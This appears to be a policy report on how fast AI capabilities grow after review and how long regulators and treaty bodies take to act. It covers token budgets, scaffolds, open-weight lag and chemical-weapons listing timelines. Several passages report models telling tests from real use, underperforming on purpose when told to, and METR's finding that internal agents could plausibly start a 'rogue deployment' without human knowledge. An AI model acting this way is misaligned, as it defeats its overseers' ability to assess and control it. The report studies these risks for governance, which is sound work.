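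Tools let a model search the web or run code, for example. A scaffold is a program around the model that splits a task into steps, keeps notes and feeds results back to the model. Any customer who can connect a program to the model can write one. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised average success on a set of software tasks by almost 40% over the best model in a basic scaffold. New models in a basic scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agent. The gap had narrowed by late 2025, though AISI could not tell why.

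Better prompting takes even fewer resources. A user can show the model a few solved examples or ask it to work step by step. Reasoning models now work step by step without being asked, so an ordinary test already includes much of that gain.

A user can also pay for more computing while the model works, so that it writes more before it answers or makes many attempts. Developers measure this text in tokens, each often a word or part of one. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

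Finally, several agents can divide a task or check each other's work, with mixed results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), which covered 260 configurations, found that on long interactive tasks, coordination overhead and spreading errors can outweigh the benefit. According to *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), that study showed that extra agents help if a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and do harm if it succeeds more often. Weak models may therefore gain the most. In *MonoScale* (2026), a small open-weight model scored 11.7% on one benchmark when it ran as three agents and 19.9% when it ran as ten agents with a memory of past failures. The higher score was about level with that of a fixed team of three GPT-5 agents.

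The times below are rough, and they assume that someone has already invented the technique.

| Source of gain | Extra cost | Time to apply | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Often under 1% of the original training | Days to weeks | Developer, holders of open weights, some customers |
| Tools and scaffolds | Mostly programmers' time | Hours to weeks | Any customer with programming access |
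| Better prompts | Almost nothing | Minutes | Any user |
| More computing at the time of use | About $10 for a long hacking attempt | Hours | Anyone who can pay |
| Many agents | Many times the tokens of one agent | Hours to days | Any customer with programming access |

Holders of open weights can use all five, and no developer can cut them off.

### Expressing gains as training computation

Davidson and colleagues used a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, to compare gains on very different tests. It is how much more training computation a developer would have needed to get the same improvement.

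1. Take a model trained with an amount of computation C and record its score without the technique.
2. Record its score with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training computation with which a model would reach that higher score unaided.
4. Divide C′ by C.

For example, in one technique they reviewed, a model generated 100 answers to each maths problem and a second model selected the most promising. With this technique, a model with 6 billion weights outscored one with 175 billion that lacked it. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so the technique helped as much as a more than 26-fold increase in training computation. The extra training took about 0.05% as much computation as the original training, although running the model then took 200 times as much computation as before.

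Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. A few estimates run into the thousands, but these deserve little trust. The team relied on published results instead of running experiments, and the researchers who published them had reason to choose tests on which their techniques did well. A very high figure can also mean that extra training barely helps on that test. The gains probably overlap, so multiplying them together would overstate their combined effect.

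Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the same measure in 2025 to the training that turns an ordinary model into a reasoning model. Its central estimate was a gain of about 10, within a range of 1 to 100, from probably less than 20% more training computation. In Anthropic's models, about half of the gain came from the training and half from longer thinking. Around a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. The estimate is loose because Epoch AI had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model was built from.

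An annual rate of improvement would be more useful to a regulator, but there is little evidence for one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that techniques applied after training improve efficiency threefold a year. If a model passed review with a tenfold margin in training computation, gains at that rate would use up the margin in about two years, though reasoning training could have used it up at once.

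### What larger budgets and a newer checkpoint revealed

The 2026 studies mostly measure how a model's performance changes as testers let it use more tokens. AISI limits its regular hacking tests to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time, but acknowledges that the results understate what the models can do. GPT-5.5, for instance, did not reliably solve one of the six longest tasks under the limit, but solved it on every attempt without the limit.

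According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthens the 80% time horizon of the leading models from roughly 2 hours to 14. Long tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts them off first. No model AISI tested completed the simulated company attack "The Last Ones" with a limit below 30 million tokens. Newer models also make better use of a high limit. For models released over the preceding year, the growth trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so the doubling times in the previous section depend partly on the token limit.

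In May 2026, AISI wrote that results on its ranges would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that all ten models tested on AISI's shorter hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On the range "The Last Ones", three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The oldest model had levelled off, probably because the range was too hard for it, and Mythos Preview had levelled off near the top.

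In other fields, the gains from larger computing budgets vary. Ten times the usual budget raised scores on a set of very hard maths problems by about 12 percentage points on average, while hundreds of times the usual budget added almost nothing on a medical test. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Larger budgets may add less in laboratory biology, where feedback is slower, but these studies did not test that.

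A newer checkpoint can also change the result. The later version of Mythos Preview, as the previous section described, was the first model to complete "Cooling Tower". On "The Last Ones" it succeeded twice as often as the earlier version, which had managed 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Two equally good versions would show a gap that wide by chance more than a third of the time, so "Cooling Tower" is stronger evidence of improvement. Anthropic also supplied the newer checkpoint to partners, so a determination that covered only the version AISI tested first would not have applied to the one they were using.

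### Missed ability and added ability

GPT-5.5 could already solve the sixth task when AISI tested it with the token limit, but the test missed this ability. The newer version of Mythos Preview had been developed further, so some of its ability may not have existed when AISI tested the first version. A regulator needs different remedies for these two cases.

Reviewers missed an ability if they could have found it with the methods available at the time, whereas an ability that depends on later training, tools or techniques was added. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) draws a related distinction between making behaviour within a model's reach more reliable and extending what the model can reach. A better score after further training does not show which of these happened. A regulator can avoid much of that difficulty by checking whether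 the methods that produced the ability existed at the time of the review. An ability that depends on a scaffold written six months later counts as added, even if the scaffold only draws out what was latent in the model, because reviewers could not have used it.

Better testing can uncover abilities that would otherwise be missed. Davidson and colleagues recommend using the best available techniques and treating the result as a lower bound on the model's ability. Reviewers can test at several budgets and see whether performance is still rising at the largest. They can also switch off a model's refusals, as AISI did in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). These methods don't fully deal with a model that behaves differently when tested. Bengio and colleagues say models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.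 By late 2025, AISI had found that models could deliberately underperform when told to, but had no evidence that they did so unprompted.

A model needs a new review when a change after training makes it more capable. Developers could be required to report each new checkpoint and have it tested before customers receive it. For scaffolds and fine-tuning by customers, Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers monitor use and block risky enhancements. Companies' own plans can be vague about later enhancements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 25% for explaining how its assessments allow for them.

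The distinction also affects whether an emergency power would help. A developer controls when it releases a new checkpoint, so a default hold on updates would give a committee time to review it. But evidence of a missed ability may not appear until the model is in use, when the available time (W) can be very short. An emergency order could then be worthwhile, provided the model still runs on the developer's servers.

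### Why training-computation thresholds weaken

Most of these gains barely change the figure that many rules rely on. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations of training computation, and the 2023 US executive order used 10^26. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for comparing a model that uses extra computing with one that had more training:

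effective powers of ten = powers of ten in training + 0.7 × powers of ten of extra computing at the time of use

In Ord's example, someone trains a model with 10^24 operations and then runs it with 10,000 times the usual computing. The effective exponent is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model performs roughly like one trained with 10^27. By the same rule, about 27 times the usual computing would make it perform like a model at the EU threshold, though it would still legally count as a 10^24 model.

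Ord notes that many techniques stop helping at some point, and that getting past that point takes real research. The cost of running a model also makes stolen or published weights less useful for large-scale use. But an attacker may need only one success, and even GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on AISI's hardest range were cheap.

Better training methods weaken the threshold further. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects estimates that the training computation needed for a given ability falls about three- or fourfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, gives a high-end figure of sixtyfold. An ability that needs 10^25 operations today would need 10^24 in about two years at the threefold rate, or in about seven months at the sixtyfold rate. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers,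 a method known as distillation. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that the small model's abilities then no longer reflect its own training run. More capable models also do not always need more training computation. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on the later training of a smaller model.

A legislature could add a lower threshold for models trained to use extra computing, as Ord suggests, though this would complicate the rule. Counting the computing at the time of use would be harder, because the same model would fall above or below the threshold depending on who was running it. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds a growing view that training thresholds still work as a first screen but are not enough on their own. That seems right, because a regulator can use training computation to decide which models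 to test first but has to base a determination about dangerous ability on the tests.

### How a model can use up its margin

Suppose a treaty restricts any model with an 80% time horizon of 40 hours or more on hacking tasks. On 1 March 2027, reviewers test a new model with 2.5 million tokens per task and measure a time horizon of 2 hours. The next review is due a year later. The example uses a sevenfold gain from a larger token budget, which matches AISI's finding. The other figures are invented.

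| Date | Change | Gain | Time horizon | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Review at 2.5 million tokens | None | 2 hours | 20-fold |
| 1 March | Same model at 50 million tokens, untested | 7-fold | 14 hours | 2.9-fold |
| 1 June | A customer publishes a better scaffold | 1.5-fold | 21 hours | 1.9-fold |
| 1 September | The developer issues a newer checkpoint | 1.6-fold | 33.6 hours | 1.2-fold |
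| 1 November | Users find a better way to combine agents | 1.25-fold | 42 hours | None |

The model crosses the threshold four months before the next review. No single change would have seemed alarming with a 20-fold margin. But if the reviewers had tested at 50 million tokens, they would have known in March that the margin was only 2.9-fold, and could have ordered an earlier retest.

Mandatory testing of each new checkpoint would have revealed the 33.6-hour horizon on 1 September, 61 days before the crossing. The invented conference in the first section took 65 days to act, so without a buffer or a faster procedure it would still have acted four days late. The example may overstate the total gain, because it multiplies gains that probably overlap. If the last three changes together only doubled the horizon, it would stop at 28 hours and the annual review would be soon enough.

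### Whether a buffer and regular retesting are enough

A supporter of scheduled review could reply that such gains are gradual, so a buffer and a retest every few months would cover them. Much of the evidence supports this. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. A tester who measured the first few doublings could therefore predict the rest fairly well.

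The gains from extra tokens also shrink as budgets grow. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. They kept improving, but at the largest budgets each tenfold increase helped less than making more independent attempts would have. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), AI agents further trained other models. On a school maths test, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the agent's token budget, and on harder tasks extra tokens soon stopped helping.

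However, a gain that looks gradual when plotted against computing power can arrive in one evening, because a user can go from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million without telling anyone. Averages also hide sudden successes. AISI found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Reviewers can deal with both problems by testing at large budgets from the start. At $10 an attempt, five attempts at each of the 71 hacking tasks that McFadyen and colleagues used would cost about $3,550, which is trivial next to the cost of developing a frontier model.

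New techniques are harder to plan for. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the leading models gained about 8 points a year on its index before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, with the change coming around the time that reasoning models appeared. A buffer sized for the old rate would have lasted about half as long as officials planned. Frequent retests would limit the damage.

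The reply is mostly sound for hosted models if reviewers test at large budgets and retest every checkpoint. It fails for open weights, because developers cannot recall them if a retest finds a new danger. On hacking tasks, AISI found that recent leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, so the problem applies to fairly capable models. A buffer for such a model would have to cover every later improvement by anyone who holds a copy, and Davidson and colleagues leave open whether those improvements have a limit. If reviewers underestimate them, neither an emergency panel nor an annual conference can recall the weights.

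## Counting releases and the time before a capability spreads

A release calendar shows how much work reviewers would face if they had to test every flagship model. It is a weaker guide to how long they would have to prevent harm from any one model, because evidence of a dangerous ability can appear well before the model's release, and the ability can keep spreading well after it.

### The calendar for 2026

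The table lists the flagship models that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI released between February and early December 2026. It leaves out smaller, cheaper or specialised versions. The dates up to May come mostly from Epoch AI. Most of the later dates come from Jozefiak's *How Stale Is Your AI?* (2026), Runeval's *Model Radar* (2026) and endoflife.date (2026), a site that tracks software versions. Tunguz (2026) gives the launch date of Kimi K3.

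| Date | Model | Developer | Days since the developer's last entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | – |
| 5 February | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | – |
| 19 February | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | – |
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 28 |
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview (partners only) | Anthropic | 61 |
| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9 |
| 20 April | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | – |
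| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 49 |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 54 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 77 |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 87 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 45 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 39 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 56 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 21 |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | About 8 months |
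| 23 October | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 99 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 40 to 69 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 75 |

The median gap is about 45 days for Anthropic, 56 for OpenAI and 93 for Moonshot, which has only two gaps. Google has a single gap of about eight months. When the four developers' releases are combined, the median gap is about two weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 some time between Opus 4.7 and Fable 5, and counting it would lower Anthropic's median to between 33 and 42 days. OpenAI's last gap would have been shorter if the company had not shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

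A treaty body that met on 1 February 2026 and planned to meet again a year later would have missed 19 flagship releases by early December. If it had met quarterly instead, it would have had eight new models to consider in May, four in August and five in November.

These counts depend heavily on which models qualify as flagships. If Google's cheaper Flash models count, its median falls to 89 days. In September, the developers in the table, together with Meta and DeepSeek, released at least ten general-purpose models of all sizes. Some of the smaller ones matter for safety, and a review limited to the largest model in each family would miss them. For example, on 29 September, 26 days after GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it describes as having "near-Astra intelligence".

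### Why the gap is not the warning time

AI models can come out days apart even when each took much longer to develop and test, because companies work on several at once and test each one before anyone outside hears of it. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview was announced, but Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before the announcement, according to Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*. Someone with access to the company's test results would have had at least that much warning, but people without access had none. Google's customers waited eight months for Gemini 4 Argon, and the longer wait gave them no more notice of it.

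The gap between releases does determine how many cases a reviewer has open at once. The entries in the table came every 16 days on average, so a body that took 65 days over each one, like the invented conference in the first section, would have about four cases open at a time. It could hire enough staff to handle them, but extra staff would not help with a case where harm was possible after 20 days. Frequent releases are therefore an argument for a larger reviewing body, and only short warnings support creating an emergency power.

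Counting releases can also give false reassurance. If developers keep their best models private, progress may continue out of public view even in a quarter with few releases.

### Seven points at which evidence can appear

Evidence that a model has a dangerous ability, or soon will, can first appear at any of seven stages. The stages overlap, and their lengths below are estimates from 2026 cases.

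| Stage | Rough length | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Months to a year | Anyone who follows the trend |
| Training | Two to five months, including internal use | The developer |
| Internal use | Weeks to months | The developer and a few evaluators |
| Access for selected partners | None to about two months | Partners and some governments |
| General release | Until the developer withdraws the model | Anyone with access |
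| A rival's equivalent | Two days to about seven weeks after the first release | The rival, then its customers |
| Open weights | About two to ten months after the first release | Everyone, permanently |

Forecasts give the longest warning but are the weakest evidence. In April, Logan Graham of Anthropic predicted that within a year Mythos Preview would "probably look quite dumb" beside newer models, according to The Decoder. That prediction is a reason to prepare, but no official could restrict a particular model on that basis.

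The length of the training stage has to be estimated from the interval between a model's training cutoff, the date its training data end, and its release. Jozefiak lists both dates. GPT-5.6 Sol came out 143 days after its cutoff and GPT-6 Astra 126 days after. For Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, the interval was between two and three months. These intervals cover both the later part of training and internal testing. They are only a rough guide, because a developer can build a new version on old data. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out about thirteen months after its cutoff.

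Outsiders rarely know when a training run begins, but at the end of November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the first training phase of its next model from November to January. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, also reports a new rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the wait could grow over time. If the feared harm is that a model speeds up work on its successors, the available time (W) ends when the company starts using the model for that work, so the rule currently guarantees only two weeks.

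In early April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave about 50 companies access to it. Fable 5, a different model, went on general release 63 days after the announcement. In that time, partners in Anthropic's security programme, Project Glasswing, found what Graham estimated were many thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, and the software's owners could start fixing them. The US government was also testing Mythos Preview, but The Decoder reported that Anthropic was blocking access for China and apparently for the European Union. If the EU could not get access, a small state without its own AI developer was unlikely to.

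Rivals can follow very quickly. GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Mythos Preview and did nearly as well on the British government's hacking tests. The security firm XBOW found that a GPT-5.5 agent given more time often matched or beat Mythos Preview at lower cost. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon later tied on the index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Astra came out two days after Fable 5.1, and Argon was out by 23 October. Two days is too short to copy a frontier model, so the companies must have been developing similar abilities in parallel. An order that named only one company's model would therefore have gained very little time.

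### What developers learn first

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gave the best outside view of internal models in 2026. Between 16 February and 16 March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told METR how their staff used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could make one that would survive a serious effort to shut it down, but it expected that to become much more plausible within months.

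This became public on 19 May, 64 days after the access ended. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 came out in between. If Anthropic used Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the announcement, it was using the model by 24 February, and so for most of METR's visit.

A company could leave the exercise silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, and could have that information redacted or anonymized. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. METR says its need for good working relationships affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. A government relying on such a report would get better evidence than a public test provides, but the evidence would arrive late and some of it would be missing.

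METR argues that periodic assessments suit the risk from internal agents better than tests tied to a public release. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise from August to October. Tests just before release are useful for other purposes, but they leave little time. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that METR published on 26 June. OpenAI released the model 13 days later.

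By November, the gap between internal and public models had apparently grown. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen anonymous sources who knew of the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely, and that staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The article does not date the models, so readers cannot tell how many months ahead the companies were. The public did learn of one ability while the model stayed inside the company, when an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

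Withholding a model from release removes the danger from customers' use of it but leaves other dangers. Mills also attributes some of the year's worst safety incidents to unreleased models, and Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the head of Anthropic, proposes legislation that would, among other things, place evaluators inside the companies with employee-like access. Outsiders would then get their first evidence about a model during its internal use rather than at release, though a foreign government would benefit only if the evaluators could report to it.

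### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the twelve days before its weights came out

W ends most clearly when a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall them. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers on 23 October and promised to release the weights by 4 November. Raschka (2026) confirms in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot released them on 4 November, 12 days after putting the model on its servers.

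Evaluators could have tested the model during those 12 days. Willison tried it on the first day, and Artificial Analysis already had a score for it. A METR evaluation, which takes one to two weeks, would have just about fitted. If an evaluator had found a dangerous ability on the first day, and the two invented bodies from the first section had had authority over Moonshot, the panel of three, which takes 8 days to decide, would have had an order in effect on 31 October. The conference would have needed until 27 December, 53 days after publication. This example concerns only timing and does not imply that K3.1 Pro was dangerous. A real order would also have needed legal force in China.

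The panel would have stopped less than it seems, because Moonshot had already published Kimi K3, and K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of that model (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Anyone with enough skill and hardware could have tried to improve K3 in the same way. Officials would have gained much more time by examining K3 when it came out in July than by issuing an emergency order in October.

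### How far open models trail

Researchers usually measure the open-weight lag by counting the days back from a new open model's release to the first public closed model with the same score. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, because Fable 5.1 had reached the same score on 1 September. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro's figure had risen to 93 days, because 29 more days had passed without a better open model. Raschka puts Kimi K3 at 95 days behind on release and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, at 175.

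| Source | Estimated lag |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| yaroslavvb | 3.4 months, ranging from 2.2 to 9.8 over time |
| Mozilla, reported by Tom's Hardware | 4 months, for Chinese models |
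| Raschka, December 2026 | 64 to 175 days at release |

Estimates differ most between public and private tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models do considerably worse on questions that are not available online. Developers can train on public questions or similar material, so private tests probably measure general ability more fairly. Most other estimates put the lag at about four months, including Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The lag has not shrunk steadily towards zero. Epoch AI found three months in 2025 and four in 2026, while yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, shows the lag shrinking from nearly ten months at the end of 2024.

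A regulator needs the opposite measure, the time from the first closed model with an ability to the first open one. For a score as high as Fable 5.1's, that time was 64 days. For the lower score of Fable 5, released on 9 June, it was at most 148 days, because K3.1 Pro had passed that score by 4 November. Both figures count from public release. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the developer has had more time than these figures suggest.

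An open model that is months behind overall can still do harm. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the open model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update.

### Falling prices

An ability also spreads when it becomes cheaper, even if the weights stay secret. GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matches GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price per token. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro. Fable 5.1, which had the same score on Raschka's scale, cost $10 and $50, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The price of that score therefore fell to a fifth within the 52 days between Fable 5.1's release and K3.1 Pro's arrival on Moonshot's servers. Anthropic's own prices fell less. Its *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 and $40, a cut of 20% for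 a better model.

The two fivefold price drops don't establish an annual rate, because each compares an expensive flagship with a model designed to be cheap. Token prices also don't reflect how many tokens a model needs to finish a task. Even so, an attacker who could afford ten attempts in early September could afford about fifty by late October. If a September assessment had dismissed a threat because the attack cost too much, officials would have needed to repeat the assessment within two months.

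### Whether regulators can use the lag

One hopeful reading of these figures is that they leave time for deliberation. A dangerous capability usually appears first in a hosted model, where the developer can monitor users and withdraw access, and reaches open weights some months later. In the meantime, officials can study the capability, defenders can repair software, and a treaty body can decide what to do about the open models that will follow. With a four-month lag, a 65-day procedure would finish with almost two months to spare.

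On the other reading, such a lag is too short for governments to use. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) makes the comparison with Congress, which can take several years to act. Some lags are also shorter than the average. The lag behind Fable 5.1 was 64 days, one day less than the invented conference took to decide. Defenders may not be able to use the time either, because a fix can show attackers where the weakness was, as the GLM 5.3 case showed.

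The hopeful reading is right for findings under powers that already exist, provided that developers report abilities well before general release. If a developer had reported an ability six weeks before general release, the time Anthropic had with Mythos Preview, and an open model had followed 64 days after release, W would have been 106 days. The conference would have finished 41 days before W ended. Its finding would have to cover every model with the ability, since an order against the first model alone would not bind the company that later released the open model.

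A state without a frontier developer cannot count on those six weeks. Unless a developer or another government shares its evidence, the state will first learn of the ability at general release. On the 2026 figures, it would then have two to five months before anyone could download a model with a similar general score, or less if open models gained the dangerous ability before their general scores caught up.

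## Timing ordinary treaties and committees

Whether a treaty body or committee can act before open models catch up with a hosted one depends mostly on what it has to decide. Negotiating a treaty or passing a statute usually takes years. Changing a technical list in an existing treaty, such as a list of banned chemicals, usually takes one to two years. Applying an existing list to a new case can take only weeks, because nobody has to write a new rule.

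### How Novichok agents reached the chemical weapons list

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, and its annex lists particular chemicals. Those in Schedule 1 face the strictest rules on declaration and inspection. Novichok agents, nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War, were not on the list when someone used one in England in 2018. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers the treaty, and its *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) gives most of the dates below.

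- 4 March 2018: an attacker poisons the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury.
- 12 April 2018, 39 days later: the OPCW confirms the identity of the chemical.
- 16 October 2018, 187 days later: the United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1.
- 14 December 2018, 59 days later: the OPCW's Director-General sends member states an evaluation of the proposal.
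- 14 January 2019, 31 days later: the Executive Council, on which 41 states sit, recommends adoption.
- 10 April 2019, 86 days later: Russia objects.
- 27 November 2019, 231 days later: the conference of all member states adopts the proposal.
- 10 December 2019, 13 days later: the Director-General notifies the member states.
- 7 June 2020, 180 days later: the change takes effect.

The decision time (D) was 826 days counting from the attack, or 600 counting from the proposal. If AI time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about 45-fold in 600 days. A computing or capability threshold that took this long to change would be badly out of date by the time it applied.

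*Article XV* of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets a timetable for most of the steps after the proposal. The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate a proposal, and the Council must make its recommendation within 90 days of receiving it. Member states then have 90 days to object. If none does, the change is approved without a vote and normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval. If a state objects, the full conference decides at its next session.

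The officials used nearly all the time they had. The evaluation came a day before its deadline, the Council acted on its last permitted day, and Russia objected four days before its deadline to do so. Without the objection, the change could have taken effect around 11 October 2019, so Russia delayed it by about eight months.

Russia objected partly on scientific grounds. According to Arms Control Today's *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC*, Russia called the proposal "clearly substandard from a scientific point of view" and dismissed one of the chemicals as theoretical. It had also submitted a rival list in November 2018. The OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records talks between Russia and the three sponsors of the first proposal from June to August 2019, and a revised Russian proposal on 24 September. The conference adopted both lists by consensus on the same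 day. Kimball, in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, writes that Russia dropped its opposition once the other states had accepted Russia's alternative list. The wait for the November conference gave the negotiators time to reach a deal, though they might have reached it sooner if the conference had met in July.

The delay did less harm than its length suggests. As Arms Control Today points out, the treaty already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not. Listing the Novichok agents therefore added only duties to declare them and accept inspections. A second exposure, in Amesbury on 30 June 2018, caused a death before any state had proposed the listing, and listing the agents would hardly have prevented it. An AI treaty could also combine a general ban with a specific list. If it banned the release of any model that gives serious help with mass-casualty weapons,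 an outdated list of thresholds would weaken inspections but would not make such a release lawful.

The starting date for D is also debatable. The Soviet chemist Vil Mirzayanov disclosed the Novichok programme in the early 1990s and published chemical structures in 2008. D is more than a decade if counted from either date. Member states had never changed the annex before 2019, so the delay may reflect a lack of political will more than a slow procedure.

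### Ozone, drugs and export controls

Other regimes change their lists faster, mainly because they make it harder for one state to hold up the decision. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its Article 2 provides a procedure, called an adjustment, for tightening the limits on chemicals the treaty already controls. The secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. If the parties cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can adopt the adjustment, provided it includes majorities of both the developing countries and the other parties. The adjustment binds every party without ratification, normally six months after official notification.

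In March 2007, several countries proposed an earlier end to the production of HCFCs, a group of refrigerants. The parties agreed on 21 September, and the change took effect on 14 May 2008, about 14 months after the proposals.

Adding a new chemical requires an amendment rather than an adjustment, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed controls on HFCs, another group of refrigerants, in 2009. The parties adopted them in Kigali in October 2016, and they took effect in January 2019. If an AI treaty copied this design, the parties could lower a threshold for training computation by adjustment, but they might need an amendment to regulate the computation a model uses when it answers. Drafters should therefore include the kinds of measurement that regulators may need later, even if the first thresholds use only one of them.

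International drug control depends more on scheduled meetings. An expert committee of the World Health Organization reviews substances, usually once a year in the autumn, and the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which has 53 member states, votes on the committee's recommendations the following March. For example, the US Drug Enforcement Administration issued a national warning on 22 September 2016 about carfentanil, an extremely strong opioid that vets use to sedate large animals. The WHO committee recommended international control at a meeting that ended on 10 November 2017, and the Commission approved this on 14 March 2018.

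The vote came 538 days after the warning but only 124 days after the committee's meeting. The Commission can therefore act about four months after the experts do, although a drug that appears just after they have met may wait another year for them to consider it. Under the 1961 drug treaty, which covers carfentanil, the decision binds each state when it receives the official notice. The separate 1971 treaty on psychotropic substances normally gives states 180 days before a decision takes full effect.

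The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that coordinate their export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Its experts consider proposals during the year, and a plenary decides by consensus in December. The arrangement is not legally binding, so each government then has to change its own rules. In December 2013, the members agreed to control "intrusion software", tools for breaking into computers and phones. The European Union applied the change at the end of 2014. The United States proposed a rule in 2015, but security researchers strongly opposed it because they feared it would obstruct their ordinary work, and the United States renegotiated the control's wording in 2017. The US rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the yearly process had approved the control.

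### Making a treaty or a statute

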